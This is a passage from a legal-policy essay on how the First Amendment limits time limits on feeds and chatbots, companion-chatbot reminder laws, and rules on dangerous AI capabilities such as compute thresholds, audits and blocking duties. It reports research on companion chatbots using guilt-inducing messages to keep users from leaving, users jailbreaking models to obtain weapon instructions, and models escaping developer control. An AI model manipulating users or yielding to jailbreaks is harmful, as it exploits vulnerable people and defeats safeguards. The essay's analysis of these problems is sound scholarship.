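Davila first asked whether the feeds expressed anything. The companies said that a feed conveys a message to users, roughly that they will find its contents interesting. He looked at how the companies build a feed. They begin by removing or demoting posts that break their rules, such as a rule against hate speech. Models then estimate how likely a particular user is to like, comment on or finish each remaining item, and the system combines these estimates into a ranking score. Employees choose the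 goal, but the user's history largely determines what appears, so someone who watches cat videos gets more of them regardless of the executives' opinion of cats.

Davila concluded that the rules were expressive but the ranking was not. Because SB 976 does not affect the rules, he saw no restriction on the companies' expression. *Moody* had left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behavior are expressive. The companies also invoked their users' right to receive information, but he replied that the law removes no posts and that minors can search for them. Since he found no likely First Amendment violation, he did not consider whether the one-hour default was content-neutral, and California did not have to justify it under either level of scrutiny. He noted that further evidence could change the outcome.

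Both states chose the same number of minutes, but Virginia's limit shut a child out of the whole service, while California's switches off one way of choosing what to show. A limit on chatbot conversations would be closer to Virginia's. Nobody at the company selects a chatbot's replies in advance, so Davila's reasoning about feeds might apply to them too. But although a child who loses a feed can still look up the same video, a user who loses access to a chatbot can't look up a reply it hasn't written yet. A court that protects AI output for the sake of its readers would therefore consider the chatbot limit a heavier burden. California's approach is better suited to features around the conversation, such as topics suggested when a user stops typing.

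### Notifications at night

SB 976 also set limits by time of day. By default, platforms could not send minors notifications overnight or during school hours, and a separate default restricted access at night. Davila suspended both in December 2024, in the earlier NetChoice case. One of his concerns was that the law let other apps do the same thing, so that a sports site could wake a child with news of a team's victory but Facebook could not.

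A federal judge has also blocked an Arkansas limit on night-time notifications to minors. According to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026), NetChoice was still fighting the state's social media laws in October. One of them would forbid algorithms or design features that could lead to suicide, drug purchases, eating disorders or addiction to the platforms. A platform could try to prevent addiction by changing its design without looking at any posts, but preventing eating disorders would almost certainly involve deciding which posts to show.

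The hours themselves are neutral, and children's sleep is a strong reason for a limit. The weakness is the choice of which companies to cover. If the state wants to stop phones from waking children, the limit should cover every app that sends unrequested notifications, including chatbots, games and sports services. A wider rule restricts more speech, but it fits its purpose better, and challengers couldn't attack it for exempting certain subjects. An exception for alarms and for messages from people the child knows would depend on function and relationship, as Indiana's exceptions for robocalls do.

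### The appeals of 2026

Federal appeals courts ruled on social media laws from Florida, Ohio, Georgia and Texas in 2026. States won three of these cases outright, but only Florida's win clearly supports writing content-neutral rules.

Florida's HB 3 bars children under fourteen from having accounts on certain platforms and requires a parent's consent for those aged fourteen and fifteen. As The Capitolist explains, it covers platforms with features such as infinite scroll, autoplay videos and push notifications. It applies only if at least 10 percent of a platform's users under sixteen spend an average of two hours or more a day on it, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*. An official can apply both conditions without reading any posts.

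The trial judge, Mark Walker, accepted that HB 3 was probably content-neutral but still blocked it in 2025, writing that "Youth are people, not mere people-in-waiting or extensions of their parents." The state appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where Judge Elizabeth Branch's majority opinion in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025) let Florida enforce the law during the appeal. According to PYMNTS, the majority agreed with Walker that the law was "likely content neutral" but found that it probably satisfied intermediate scrutiny. The panel was divided, and AEI's *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media* lists the level of scrutiny among the points in dispute.

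In October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit threw out Walker's injunction, as Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* reports. MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026) quotes the court's remark that Truth Social, President Trump's platform, "is just as likely as Instagram to be affected." The remark suggests the court saw no political preference in the law's conditions. Walker and Branch agreed that the law was neutral but disagreed about the result, so neutral conditions only moved the dispute to tailoring. Florida's conditions are easier to defend as neutral than Virginia's, even though Florida's law is far harsher. It bars younger children from having accounts, while Virginia's would have allowed them an hour a day on each platform.

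Ohio's law requires a parent's consent before a child under sixteen can open an account. A trial court permanently blocked it, and on appeal in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), the Sixth Circuit judges split three ways. Judge Clay considered the law content-based because it invited officials to consider a site's subject matter, music and celebrities when deciding whether children were likely to use it, and because it exempted comment sections on established news sites. He still thought it survived strict scrutiny. Judge Batchelder doubted that strict scrutiny was the right test but voted for Ohio because NetChoice had not met its burden in a facial challenge. Judge Ritz thought the law failed strict scrutiny.

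Two of the three judges therefore applied strict scrutiny, and only one of them thought the law passed. Clay distinguished the violent video games case because Ohio did not restrict what children could see once a parent had agreed. He also found the evidence stronger than California's had been in that case. It included a U.S. Surgeon General's report that linked harm to children's time on platforms and lost sleep, as well as to content. He thought a parent's involvement would itself reduce the harm of unsupervised use. In Virginia, Giles considered similar evidence and a law that gave parents a similar role, and she reached the opposite conclusion. NetChoice planned to appeal the Ohio ruling, according to So's *Split Cincinnati court rules to reinstate Ohio law on parental consent* (2026).

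NetChoice's First Amendment claim against Georgia's SB 351 failed in the Eleventh Circuit on October 15 because NetChoice did not meet the burden of a facial challenge. The law requires age checks and a parent's consent for users under sixteen, and limits the personal data that platforms can use to show them advertisements. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) gives long extracts from the opinion. NetChoice had named some of the websites the law covered but had not provided even a full list of its own affected members, so the judges could not weigh the lawful applications against the unlawful ones, as *Moody* requires. They did not decide whether the law was content-neutral, and a single company with evidence about its own service could still sue.

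Texas's H.B. 18 requires platforms to keep known minors from seeing posts that promote suicide, eating disorders, drug use, bullying and other listed harms. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), Judge Dana Douglas of the Fifth Circuit held that Section 230 probably overrides this requirement, because a platform can't comply without monitoring and removing what other people post. She did not decide the constitutional questions. The law exempts services that mainly provide news, sports or commerce, much as Virginia's does, but she didn't say whether that makes it content-based.

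Time limits are less vulnerable to challenges under Section 230, because a platform can enforce them without screening anyone's posts. In the Georgia case, the Eleventh Circuit likewise found that Section 230 did not affect the advertising rule, which governs what platforms themselves do with personal data. This advantage matters less for chatbots, whose replies arguably come from the company that runs them and not from other users.

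The Ohio and Texas rulings could also affect who can challenge a chatbot law. Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice could not assert the rights of its members' young users, although Giles had let it do so in Virginia. Douglas held that a student who wanted to see certain kinds of posts could not challenge the Texas filtering rule without a specific connection to someone who would post them. Such rulings could keep the best argument for protecting AI output out of some cases, because that argument relies on the rights of the people who read it. A user locked out of a chatbot by a time limit would face less of an obstacle, since that injury is direct.

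### Three-hour reminders for companion chatbots

The first American laws on companion chatbots required reminders rather than time limits. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. As enacted, it requires operators to remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, at least every three hours of continuing interaction. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users of any age that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that.

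Other states followed in 2026. Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires a notice every three hours, or every hour for minors. It also bars operators from using certain manipulative techniques on minors, such as having a chatbot pretend to be distressed when the user wants to leave.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that would require a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, for adults as well as children. Emotional companion services would have to offer an easy way to exit and stop promptly when the user asks. Providers would also need a mode for minors with time limits.

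These four laws combine clauses that depend on time, age or a button with clauses that depend on what someone says. All four contain safeguards against self-harm, which require the operator to look at the conversation.

| Rule | Clauses with a neutral trigger | Clauses that look at content |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | Limits on sexual material for minors; an exclusion for game characters that can't discuss certain topics |
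| New York's companion law | Notice to all users at the start and every three hours | A definition that refers to emotional questions and personal matters |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Notice every hour for minors and every three hours for others | Ban on feigned distress and other manipulative messages to minors |
| China's draft of December 2025 | Reminder after two hours; an easy exit | Duty to detect users' emotions and dependence; bans on listed subjects |

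The definitions could cause more trouble than the reminders. SB 243 excludes video game characters, but only if they discuss nothing beyond the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A challenger could argue, as NetChoice did in Virginia, that every application of the law depends on a definition that sorts services by topic. New York's definition depends partly on whether the system sustains a dialogue about matters personal to the user. A definition based on memory would be safer. It could cover any system offered to the public that stores details from one conversation and uses them in later ones, whatever those details concern. That would include many general assistants and homework tutors, so the law would be neutral but would fit its purpose less closely.

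A required reminder is also compelled speech, even if its trigger is neutral, and a judge blocked Colorado's hourly notices about social media on that ground. California's message is milder because it makes no medical claim. It states a fact about the product, "This chatbot is not human," but it also advises the user to "take a break." A legislature could replace that advice with another fact, such as "You have been using this app for three hours," which would fit *Zauderer* better and might give the user more information.

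An actual time limit would need stronger evidence because it would stop people from reading and writing, even though it wouldn't compel anything. After Virginia's defeat, a state could apply one limit to every companion system, without exempting games or subjects, and set it as a default that users or their parents can change. The state would still have to decide how to treat age checks. The Supreme Court accepted them in *Paxton* for material that minors have no right to see, but most conversations with a chatbot don't contain such material.

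### Evidence on time, loneliness and reminders

A state that wanted to limit how long people use a chatbot would probably cite a trial by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks and sent more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less time with other people.

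That finding is weaker support for a time limit than it looks, because the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot. Heavy use may make people lonely, but people who were already lonely may also have chosen to use the chatbot more. The average participant spent only about five minutes a day on it, so the trial can't show what happens after three hours. The participants were adults, whereas most of the limits states have proposed apply to minors.

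The random assignments produced less consistent results. The voice versions seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but less so among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness, yet they were linked to less dependence than open-ended ones. Non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. A legislature that restricted personal topics would therefore be writing a content-based rule without good evidence that it had chosen the right topics. Total use is a better candidate for regulation because it showed a more consistent pattern, but the state would still need an experiment that changes how long people use a chatbot.

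The evidence suggests that reminders do little to change behavior. TikTok introduced a default setting that interrupted teenagers after an hour and asked for a passcode to continue. National Public Radio reported in 2024, from documents in Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, that in TikTok's own tests the tool reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4 percent. When OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, it published no evidence that they shorten conversations. Under *Turner*, a state has to show that its rule will materially reduce the harm, and a challenger could use TikTok's figures against any law that relies on a prompt people can dismiss.

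Limits that people choose for themselves have worked better. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some of about 2,000 American adults a tool for setting daily limits on their phone apps. Access to the tool reduced their use of social media and similar apps by about 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. The participants had volunteered for a study, and teenagers might respond differently. But a law requiring every companion app to offer such a tool would burden speech very little, since nobody would have to use it, and the state could cite a randomized experiment to support it.

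Limits on use also have to deal with chatbots that try to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 conversations in which users of popular companion apps said goodbye. In 37 percent of them, the chatbot replied with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased engagement after saying goodbye by up to fourteen times. Washington's ban on feigned distress addresses this directly, but enforcing it requires reading the messages. The Chinese draft's requirement of a prompt exit is closer to a content-neutral rule. Such a rule could require an app to end the session when a user presses a button to leave, and to send nothing more for several hours, regardless of what the messages would contain.

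### What a clock doesn't measure

Some harm happens long before any reasonable time limit would take effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain, on how well AI models can change people's minds about political issues. The conversations averaged about nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. Between a third and a half of the effect remained a month later.

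A state might consider limiting the number of replies, since the exchange itself seems to add to the persuasive effect, but a limit strict enough to stop a nine-minute conversation would also stop someone from getting help with a tax form. The experiments also found that models persuaded people largely by filling their replies with factual claims, and that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A limit on length would restrict accurate and false claims alike. Bad advice about medication or fasting can also cause harm in the first minute.

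People can also avoid a limit by changing services. Virginia's one-hour limit applied to each service separately. According to a figure in the Ohio court record, eighth and tenth graders spent an average of three and a half hours a day on social media in 2021. A teenager who divided that time evenly among four apps would spend about 52 minutes on each and never reach Virginia's limit. Users of companion chatbots can also switch to a second one, which may have no limit. SB 243 leaves a gap even within one service because it doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so an operator might restart the three hours whenever the user closes the app for a few minutes.

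A phone's operating system could count total time across apps, and many phones already show their owners how long they spend on each. Requiring this count to include every companion app would be content-neutral and fairly easy to enforce, but it would miss laptops and shared devices. A central record of each person's use would cover those devices, but it would reduce privacy and be hard to reconcile with the right to speak and read anonymously.

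Adults are the largest group these rules leave mostly unprotected. New York's notices and the reminders in China's draft cover adults, but SB 243's break reminders don't, and neither did the one-hour defaults in Virginia and California. The courts in these cases accepted that states have a strong interest in protecting children. A state has much less authority to protect adults from their own choice to talk to a chatbot all night. Sunstein's example of a law that allowed AI use for only fifteen minutes each evening shows how badly a strict limit could fail. A default that adults can switch off would be easier to defend, but the people who need it most may also be the most likely to switch it off.

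## Can rules on dangerous capabilities avoid judging what a model says?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen and spread it through a crowded building, and the chatbot gives instructions that work. Message caps, time limits and provenance marks would not prevent this, because the harm comes from the information in the answer. A law against such answers has to distinguish them from a biology lesson, which makes the law content-based. Legislatures have therefore tended to regulate what happens before the answer, such as how much computing power went into training the model, how well the developer secures it, and what the developer reports. These rules are easier to defend in court, but they protect people only if the things they regulate correspond to the actual danger.

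### Salib's case for regulating outputs

Salib thinks AI safety rules can't achieve their main aim without judging what models say. Nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, so a legislature can't write a standard for safe weights or specify training data that would guarantee them. Salib concludes that the law has to let models produce outputs, check those outputs for danger and attach consequences to the results. These could range from liability for each bad output to an order keeping the model off the market.

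Salib also wants the law to cover a "buffer zone" of outputs that are not catastrophic in themselves but are close to those that are. Users often get around a model's safety training with clever prompts (jailbreaking). If a model explains in testing how to make tear gas or rat poison, someone may well get it to explain how to make the nerve agent VX once millions of people can try.

If outputs are protected speech, the buffer zone is the part of the law most likely to fail. An official can tell instructions for a toxin from instructions for bubble bath only by reading them, so strict scrutiny applies. Salib accepts that a ban limited to substances like VX might survive. But a ban that extends to rat poison restricts much less dangerous speech as a precaution, and strict scrutiny leaves little room for that. The incitement test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) also fits these laws poorly,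 because it requires speech directed at producing imminent lawless action. No person intends an output that the developer tried to prevent, and a regulator who tests a model before release acts long before any harm is imminent.

Salib argues that a model's output is nobody's protected speech, which would avoid this problem, but courts have not adopted that argument. If they reject it, a legislature may have to choose between a narrow law that courts would uphold and a broad one that would be effective but might be struck down.

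### Regulating development instead

Many safety duties, however, don't restrict answers at all. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) defended California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed later that year. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded the possibility of certain extremely hazardous capabilities, such as enabling biological weapons that cause mass casualties, or to take precautions against such uses. Critics said that this would restrict both code, in the form of weights, and what models could say.

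Salib and colleagues replied that model weights express nothing, because no human writes or can read them. A law that keeps a developer from publishing dangerous weights restricts the weights because of what they do. The law might keep some models off the market, but that doesn't make it censorship, just as a ban on fires in a dry year isn't censorship even though it also keeps protesters from burning effigies.

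The claim that weights express nothing relies on a test of whether conduct conveys "a particularized message." The Supreme Court has not always required such a message. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), it pointed out that this requirement would leave Jackson Pollock's paintings unprotected. But the comparison with the fire ban holds even if weights express something, because the state's reason for restricting them is unrelated to expression.

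The reply is weaker on precautions against dangerous answers. Salib and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the bill might regulate outputs, and they defend it mainly by arguing that outputs are generally not protected human expression. A judge who disagreed would return to the problem Salib described. The reply does protect rules about building and guarding a model, but those rules might not stop the model from giving the answer about the pathogen.

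### What courts have decided about software

The idea that a law can regulate what software does, apart from what it expresses, comes from a series of appeals court decisions. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a license first. Programmers can read source code, and another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The Ninth Circuit held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expressive because it lets them state ideas precisely and check each other's work.

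Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, say that the court in *Bernstein* refused to protect object code, and they compare model weights to it. But the court expressed no opinion on object code, as a later federal appeals opinion points out. *Bernstein* also isn't binding, because the court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case and the rehearing never took place.

The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which concerned another professor and the same export rules. It held that the First Amendment protects source code generally, comparing it to a musical score that only trained people can read. But it also held that courts reviewing a restriction should consider what the code can do, and it sent the case back for intermediate scrutiny.

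The most useful precedent for a content-neutral rule is Judge Jon Newman's Second Circuit opinion in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs so that people could copy them. Film studios sued under a federal law against distributing such tools. Newman agreed that the program was partly speech, since programmers could learn from it, but the law applied to it only because it could make a computer unlock a DVD. He compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be content-neutral even if some of the keys had slogans on them. The law passed intermediate scrutiny because one click could send the program around the world, and Corley had suggested no narrower way to prevent that.

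Newman wrote before *Reed*, when courts looked first at the government's purpose, but his conclusion seems to have survived. Mark and Scher cite *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), in which another federal appeals court held that the same copyright law doesn't target the expressive side of code.

Some software may not count as speech. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit considered a program that generated signals to buy or sell currency futures. Its sellers had told customers to follow the signals without second-guessing them. The court held that the First Amendment did not excuse the sellers from registering as trading advisers, because signals that people follow mechanically don't engage their minds as speech does.

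*Vartuli* would help a state regulate AI agents that send commands to other machines. It would help much less with the chatbot's instructions about the pathogen, because the user has to understand them and carry them out. *Corley* is limited in the same way. Corley had compared his program to a recipe or a blueprint, and Newman rejected the comparison because a recipe "cannot yield any functional result without human comprehension of its content." His reasoning supports restricting software that breaks into a power plant, but under it, written instructions for a weapon would be ordinary speech.

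### Files that print guns

A file that a machine can turn into a weapon is somewhere between a program and a recipe. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, unless the recipient has a manufacturer's license. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for an untraceable plastic pistol, sued.

Defense Distributed lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026. Judge Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* held that the First Amendment does not cover "[p]urely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent." To decide whether code is covered, a court has to consider its technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates. Krause rejected the comparison with musical scores because a score has no purely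 functional use. She thought code was better compared to navigational charts, which some courts treat as products even though they convey information.

The ruling doesn't settle whether the gun files are speech. The company lost because its complaint didn't explain what the files did, and it had declined a chance to add the details. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the decision improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, since the court accepted that some code is speech. In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). The company then asked the Supreme Court to take it, arguing that other appeals courts consider function only after they have treated code as speech (The Firearm Blog, *Defense Distributed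 Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*). By September 25, the justices had told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

Under Krause's approach, model weights look mostly functional, because people usually download them to run a model. A researcher who published weights so that colleagues could study them would have an argument more like Bernstein's. A larger problem is that a model's function is often to write text for people to read, whereas DeCSS produces an unlocked film and a gun file produces a pistol. Mark and Scher themselves raise the objection that a language model's function is expressive. If a law defines a dangerous function as the ability to explain how to make a biological weapon, a court may decide that the law regulates explanations.

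### Training compute

A training-compute threshold avoids that problem because nobody has to ask the model anything. It counts the arithmetic operations that a developer used in training. California's threshold in SB 53 is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup>. A common estimate is

C = 6ND,

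where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is above the European threshold and below California's.

Challengers could call the threshold speaker-based, since it singles out the developers with the most computing power. California would answer that larger training runs produce more dangerous models, which is the kind of special characteristic that justified different treatment in *TikTok*. That answer was more convincing when developers needed more computing power to make a model much more capable. They now get similar abilities from smaller models by using better methods and by training them on larger models' answers.

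Suppose the computing needed for an ability halves every eight months. After two years it has fallen to an eighth, so an ability that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, far below California's threshold. The threshold also doesn't count the computing a model uses to answer a question, although a small model can often solve harder problems if it works for longer.

Compute thresholds can also miss specialized models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most models but 10<sup>23</sup> for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold better reflects the danger of biological models, but it depends on what the training data is about, so a challenger could call it a content distinction. California could lower its threshold for all models, but that would burden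 many developers whose models pose little risk. The AI Act lets the European Commission designate smaller models as systemic risks, which requires officials to assess what each model can do.

### Security, incident reports and audits

Securing a model's weights is useful whatever the model's size, because someone who steals them can remove the safeguards and run the model privately. Regulators can judge compliance with a security duty by how hard the weights are to steal. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models that pose a systemic risk, while SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights. Legally, a duty to prevent theft resembles a duty to lock a laboratory. It raises a serious First Amendment question only if it also stops developers from giving their weights away. But securing the weights doesn't make the model safer for the people who use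 it, and a competitor can still train a smaller model on the original model's answers without access to the weights.

Incident reports track danger more directly. Developers must report events, such as a theft, an injury or a model escaping its developer's control, so a small model that helped to cause a death would matter as much as a large one. SB 53 loses this advantage by applying the duty only to developers above its compute threshold. A state could extend it to all developers with little added burden, since most would have nothing to report. The duty still compels speech, as SB 53's publication duties do. It also works only after something has gone wrong and the developer has noticed, and developers are unlikely to notice if the model is running on a stranger's computer.

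An outside audit checks whether a company follows a standard. The auditor can confirm that the company ran its tests, kept records and gave someone the power to stop a release, all without grading the model's answers. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard to apply.

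These deadlines implement voluntary commitments, so they restrict nobody's speech unless the government pressures companies into making them. A legislature could make the commitments a legal duty and extend it to companies with small models. The duty would remain content-neutral as long as the standards concerned procedures. If the standards required auditors to decide which answers were too dangerous, the duty would raise the same problem as a direct ban. A company can also follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model, because nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably refuse dangerous requests.

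### Licensing and staged release

A licensing rule can require a developer to get approval before training a model, releasing its weights or letting customers use it on the developer's computers. Mark and Scher compare this to the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. If the First Amendment covers models, however, a licensing rule is a prior restraint, which blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it later. Mark and Scher say such a rule needs clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

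They add that a content-neutral time, place and manner rule doesn't need these safeguards. This overstates *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), in which the Supreme Court upheld a permit requirement for large park events. The Court said that even a content-neutral permit system needs standards clear enough to guide officials and let judges check their decisions. A licensing system that let an agency refuse any model it considered unsafe would not meet that requirement.

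Whether a licensing rule is content-neutral depends on the license's conditions. An agency could require secure storage and a completed audit without reading the model's answers. If it also required the model to refuse questions about pathogens, that condition would probably be content-based. A license can cover smaller models too, but every extra application slows the agency down. Mark and Scher worry that administrative procedure is already too slow for AI.

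Staged release is simpler to administer. A developer might have to limit a new model to 1,000 users for a month, then 100,000 for another month, before opening it to everyone. The rule measures time and the number of users, so its trigger is about as neutral as a message cap's. It gives testers time to find problems but doesn't identify any itself, and a single early user could still ask about the pathogen. A small model could go through the same stages, but staging would be useless for downloadable weights because any of the first 1,000 users could post a copy.

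### A duty to test for dangerous answers and block them

The most direct rule would require a developer to ask its model for help with biological weapons, have experts judge the answers, and block those that would help an attacker. Mark and Scher describe such tests as aimed at conduct, and contrast them with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. The comparison shows that the tests don't take a political side, but a rule can be content-based without taking sides. Mark and Scher accept that tests for biological threats will likely require filtering text by content, and that strict scrutiny would then apply.

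Salib makes another argument for the lighter test, on the assumption that AI output is a tool for speech. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), the Supreme Court treated a zoning rule for adult cinemas as content-neutral because the city wanted to prevent crime in the neighborhood, not to suppress the films. Similarly, he argues, a state that blocks weapon instructions is worried about mass death, not about ideas. But in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Court said that listeners' reactions to speech are not the secondary effects it meant in *Renton*. The pathogen instructions are dangerous because the reader learns from them, whereas crime near a cinema doesn't depend on the film teaching anyone how to commit it.

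*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is a closer parallel to rules on dangerous capabilities. An advocacy group wanted to train two designated terrorist organizations to resolve disputes peacefully. A federal ban on material support forbade this. The government argued that the ban regulated conduct, but the Court disagreed because whether the group could speak depended on what it said, and the ban forbade advice drawn from specialized knowledge. The Court still upheld the ban under a demanding test, without requiring proof that either organization was about to attack.

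That makes *Holder* the best precedent for a blocking duty, even though it suggests that the duty is content-based. Mark and Scher think a court would accept the comparison more readily for biological weapons than for the danger of losing control of an AI system, which may seem too abstract. But the ban in *Holder* covered only support coordinated with or directed to designated organizations, while a blocking duty would affect every user, including students and vaccine researchers.

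One precedent on printed weapon instructions is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a federal trial judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. To block a publication, the government normally has to show that it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and the judge thought this article met that standard. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

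A legislature could try to avoid grading answers by measuring what people achieve with them. Researchers could give untrained volunteers a harmless laboratory task, let half use the model, and compare how many in each group succeed. The law would apply if the model raised the success rate by more than a set amount. The experiment would produce good evidence of danger, and it could catch a small model that a compute threshold misses. But the developer would still have to find and block the helpful answers, so *Holder* would probably still apply.

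A state's rule is most likely to survive strict scrutiny if it requires developers to block only specific, usable help with weapons that could kill many people. The state can let developers decide whether to add Salib's buffer zone by making their models also refuse questions about topics such as rat poison.

### When help becomes part of a crime

A state avoids strict scrutiny if a model's answer falls under the exception for speech integral to crime. The Supreme Court stated the exception in *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), a case about picketing meant to force a company into an illegal agreement. The Court said the First Amendment did not protect speech that was "an integral part of conduct in violation of a valid criminal statute." In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), it treated soliciting a crime, or intentionally helping with one, as unprotected speech.

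Liability for dangerous instructions depends heavily on the speaker's state of mind. Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends it to be used in a violent federal crime, or knows that the student intends to use it in one. An employee who built a chatbot to help a group plan an attack would be guilty under that law whether the employee or the chatbot gave the instructions. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let murder victims' relatives sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals.

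Salib and colleagues write that the capabilities SB 1047 targeted "would almost certainly fall into one of those categories," meaning speech integral to crime or speech that helps terrorists. That seems too confident, because a company whose model answers a stranger's question usually doesn't know of a planned crime or want to help with one, and the person asking may be a student. Salib's own objection to the incitement test also applies here, since no human intends the dangerous output.

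The exception becomes more useful when the user reveals a plan. If someone tells a chatbot that he wants to infect a crowd, and the company's staff see the conversation and let the chatbot keep helping, a prosecutor could argue that they knowingly assisted him. A state could require companies to cut off a user in that situation. The rule would depend on what the user said, but it would mostly restrict help with a crime. It wouldn't apply to an attacker who hides his purpose.

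### Models and answers that the triggers miss

A small laboratory could train a biology model with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and post its weights online. SB 53 would not apply, and the AI Act's heaviest duties would apply only if the Commission designated the model. Even excellent security would not restrict access to weights the laboratory had published, and the laboratory might never learn of an incident involving someone's private copy. A state could require a license for every model, regardless of size, but it would then have to justify that burden for thousands of harmless models.

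A large developer might comply with every process duty, including guarding the weights, having an auditor confirm that the tests took place, and releasing the model in stages. A user could still find a prompt that nobody had tested and get the model to answer the question about the pathogen. If the developer's only duties are content-neutral, the answer itself breaks no rule. Criminal law can punish a user who acts on the answer, though perhaps only after people have died.

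A state can also regulate the later steps that turn instructions into a weapon. It could require companies that make DNA to order to check each customer and screen each sequence for known pathogens. Such a rule regulates the sale of a physical product, so it should raise few First Amendment problems, and it would apply no matter which model produced the instructions. It wouldn't stop someone who can get the pathogen another way.

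## What is gained and lost when a content rule is rewritten as a neutral one?

Some harms come from the content an AI system produces, such as a fake nude photograph of a real person or a message urging a teenager to commit suicide. Limits on volume, hours or computing power can't single out that content. Minnesota, Arkansas and California have passed laws aimed at harms like these. Courts have suspended the Minnesota and Arkansas laws, at least for now, so legislators have reason to ask what would happen if they rewrote such a law as a neutral one.

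### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, which took effect on August 1, 2026, bars anyone who controls a website, app or other software from letting people use it to "nudify" a photo or video. To nudify is to make a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate part the original didn't show. The law makes no exception for people who consent to such an image. The state can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each use, and the person in the image can sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages. The law exempts software that requires substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, so a skilled editor may still make the same image in Photoshop.

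Most laws on sexual deepfakes penalize the people who make the images, according to MTSU's *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology*, but Minnesota's applies to the companies that supply the tools. Only one legislator voted against the bill, after three women testified that a man they trusted had used AI to make pornographic images of them and dozens of others.

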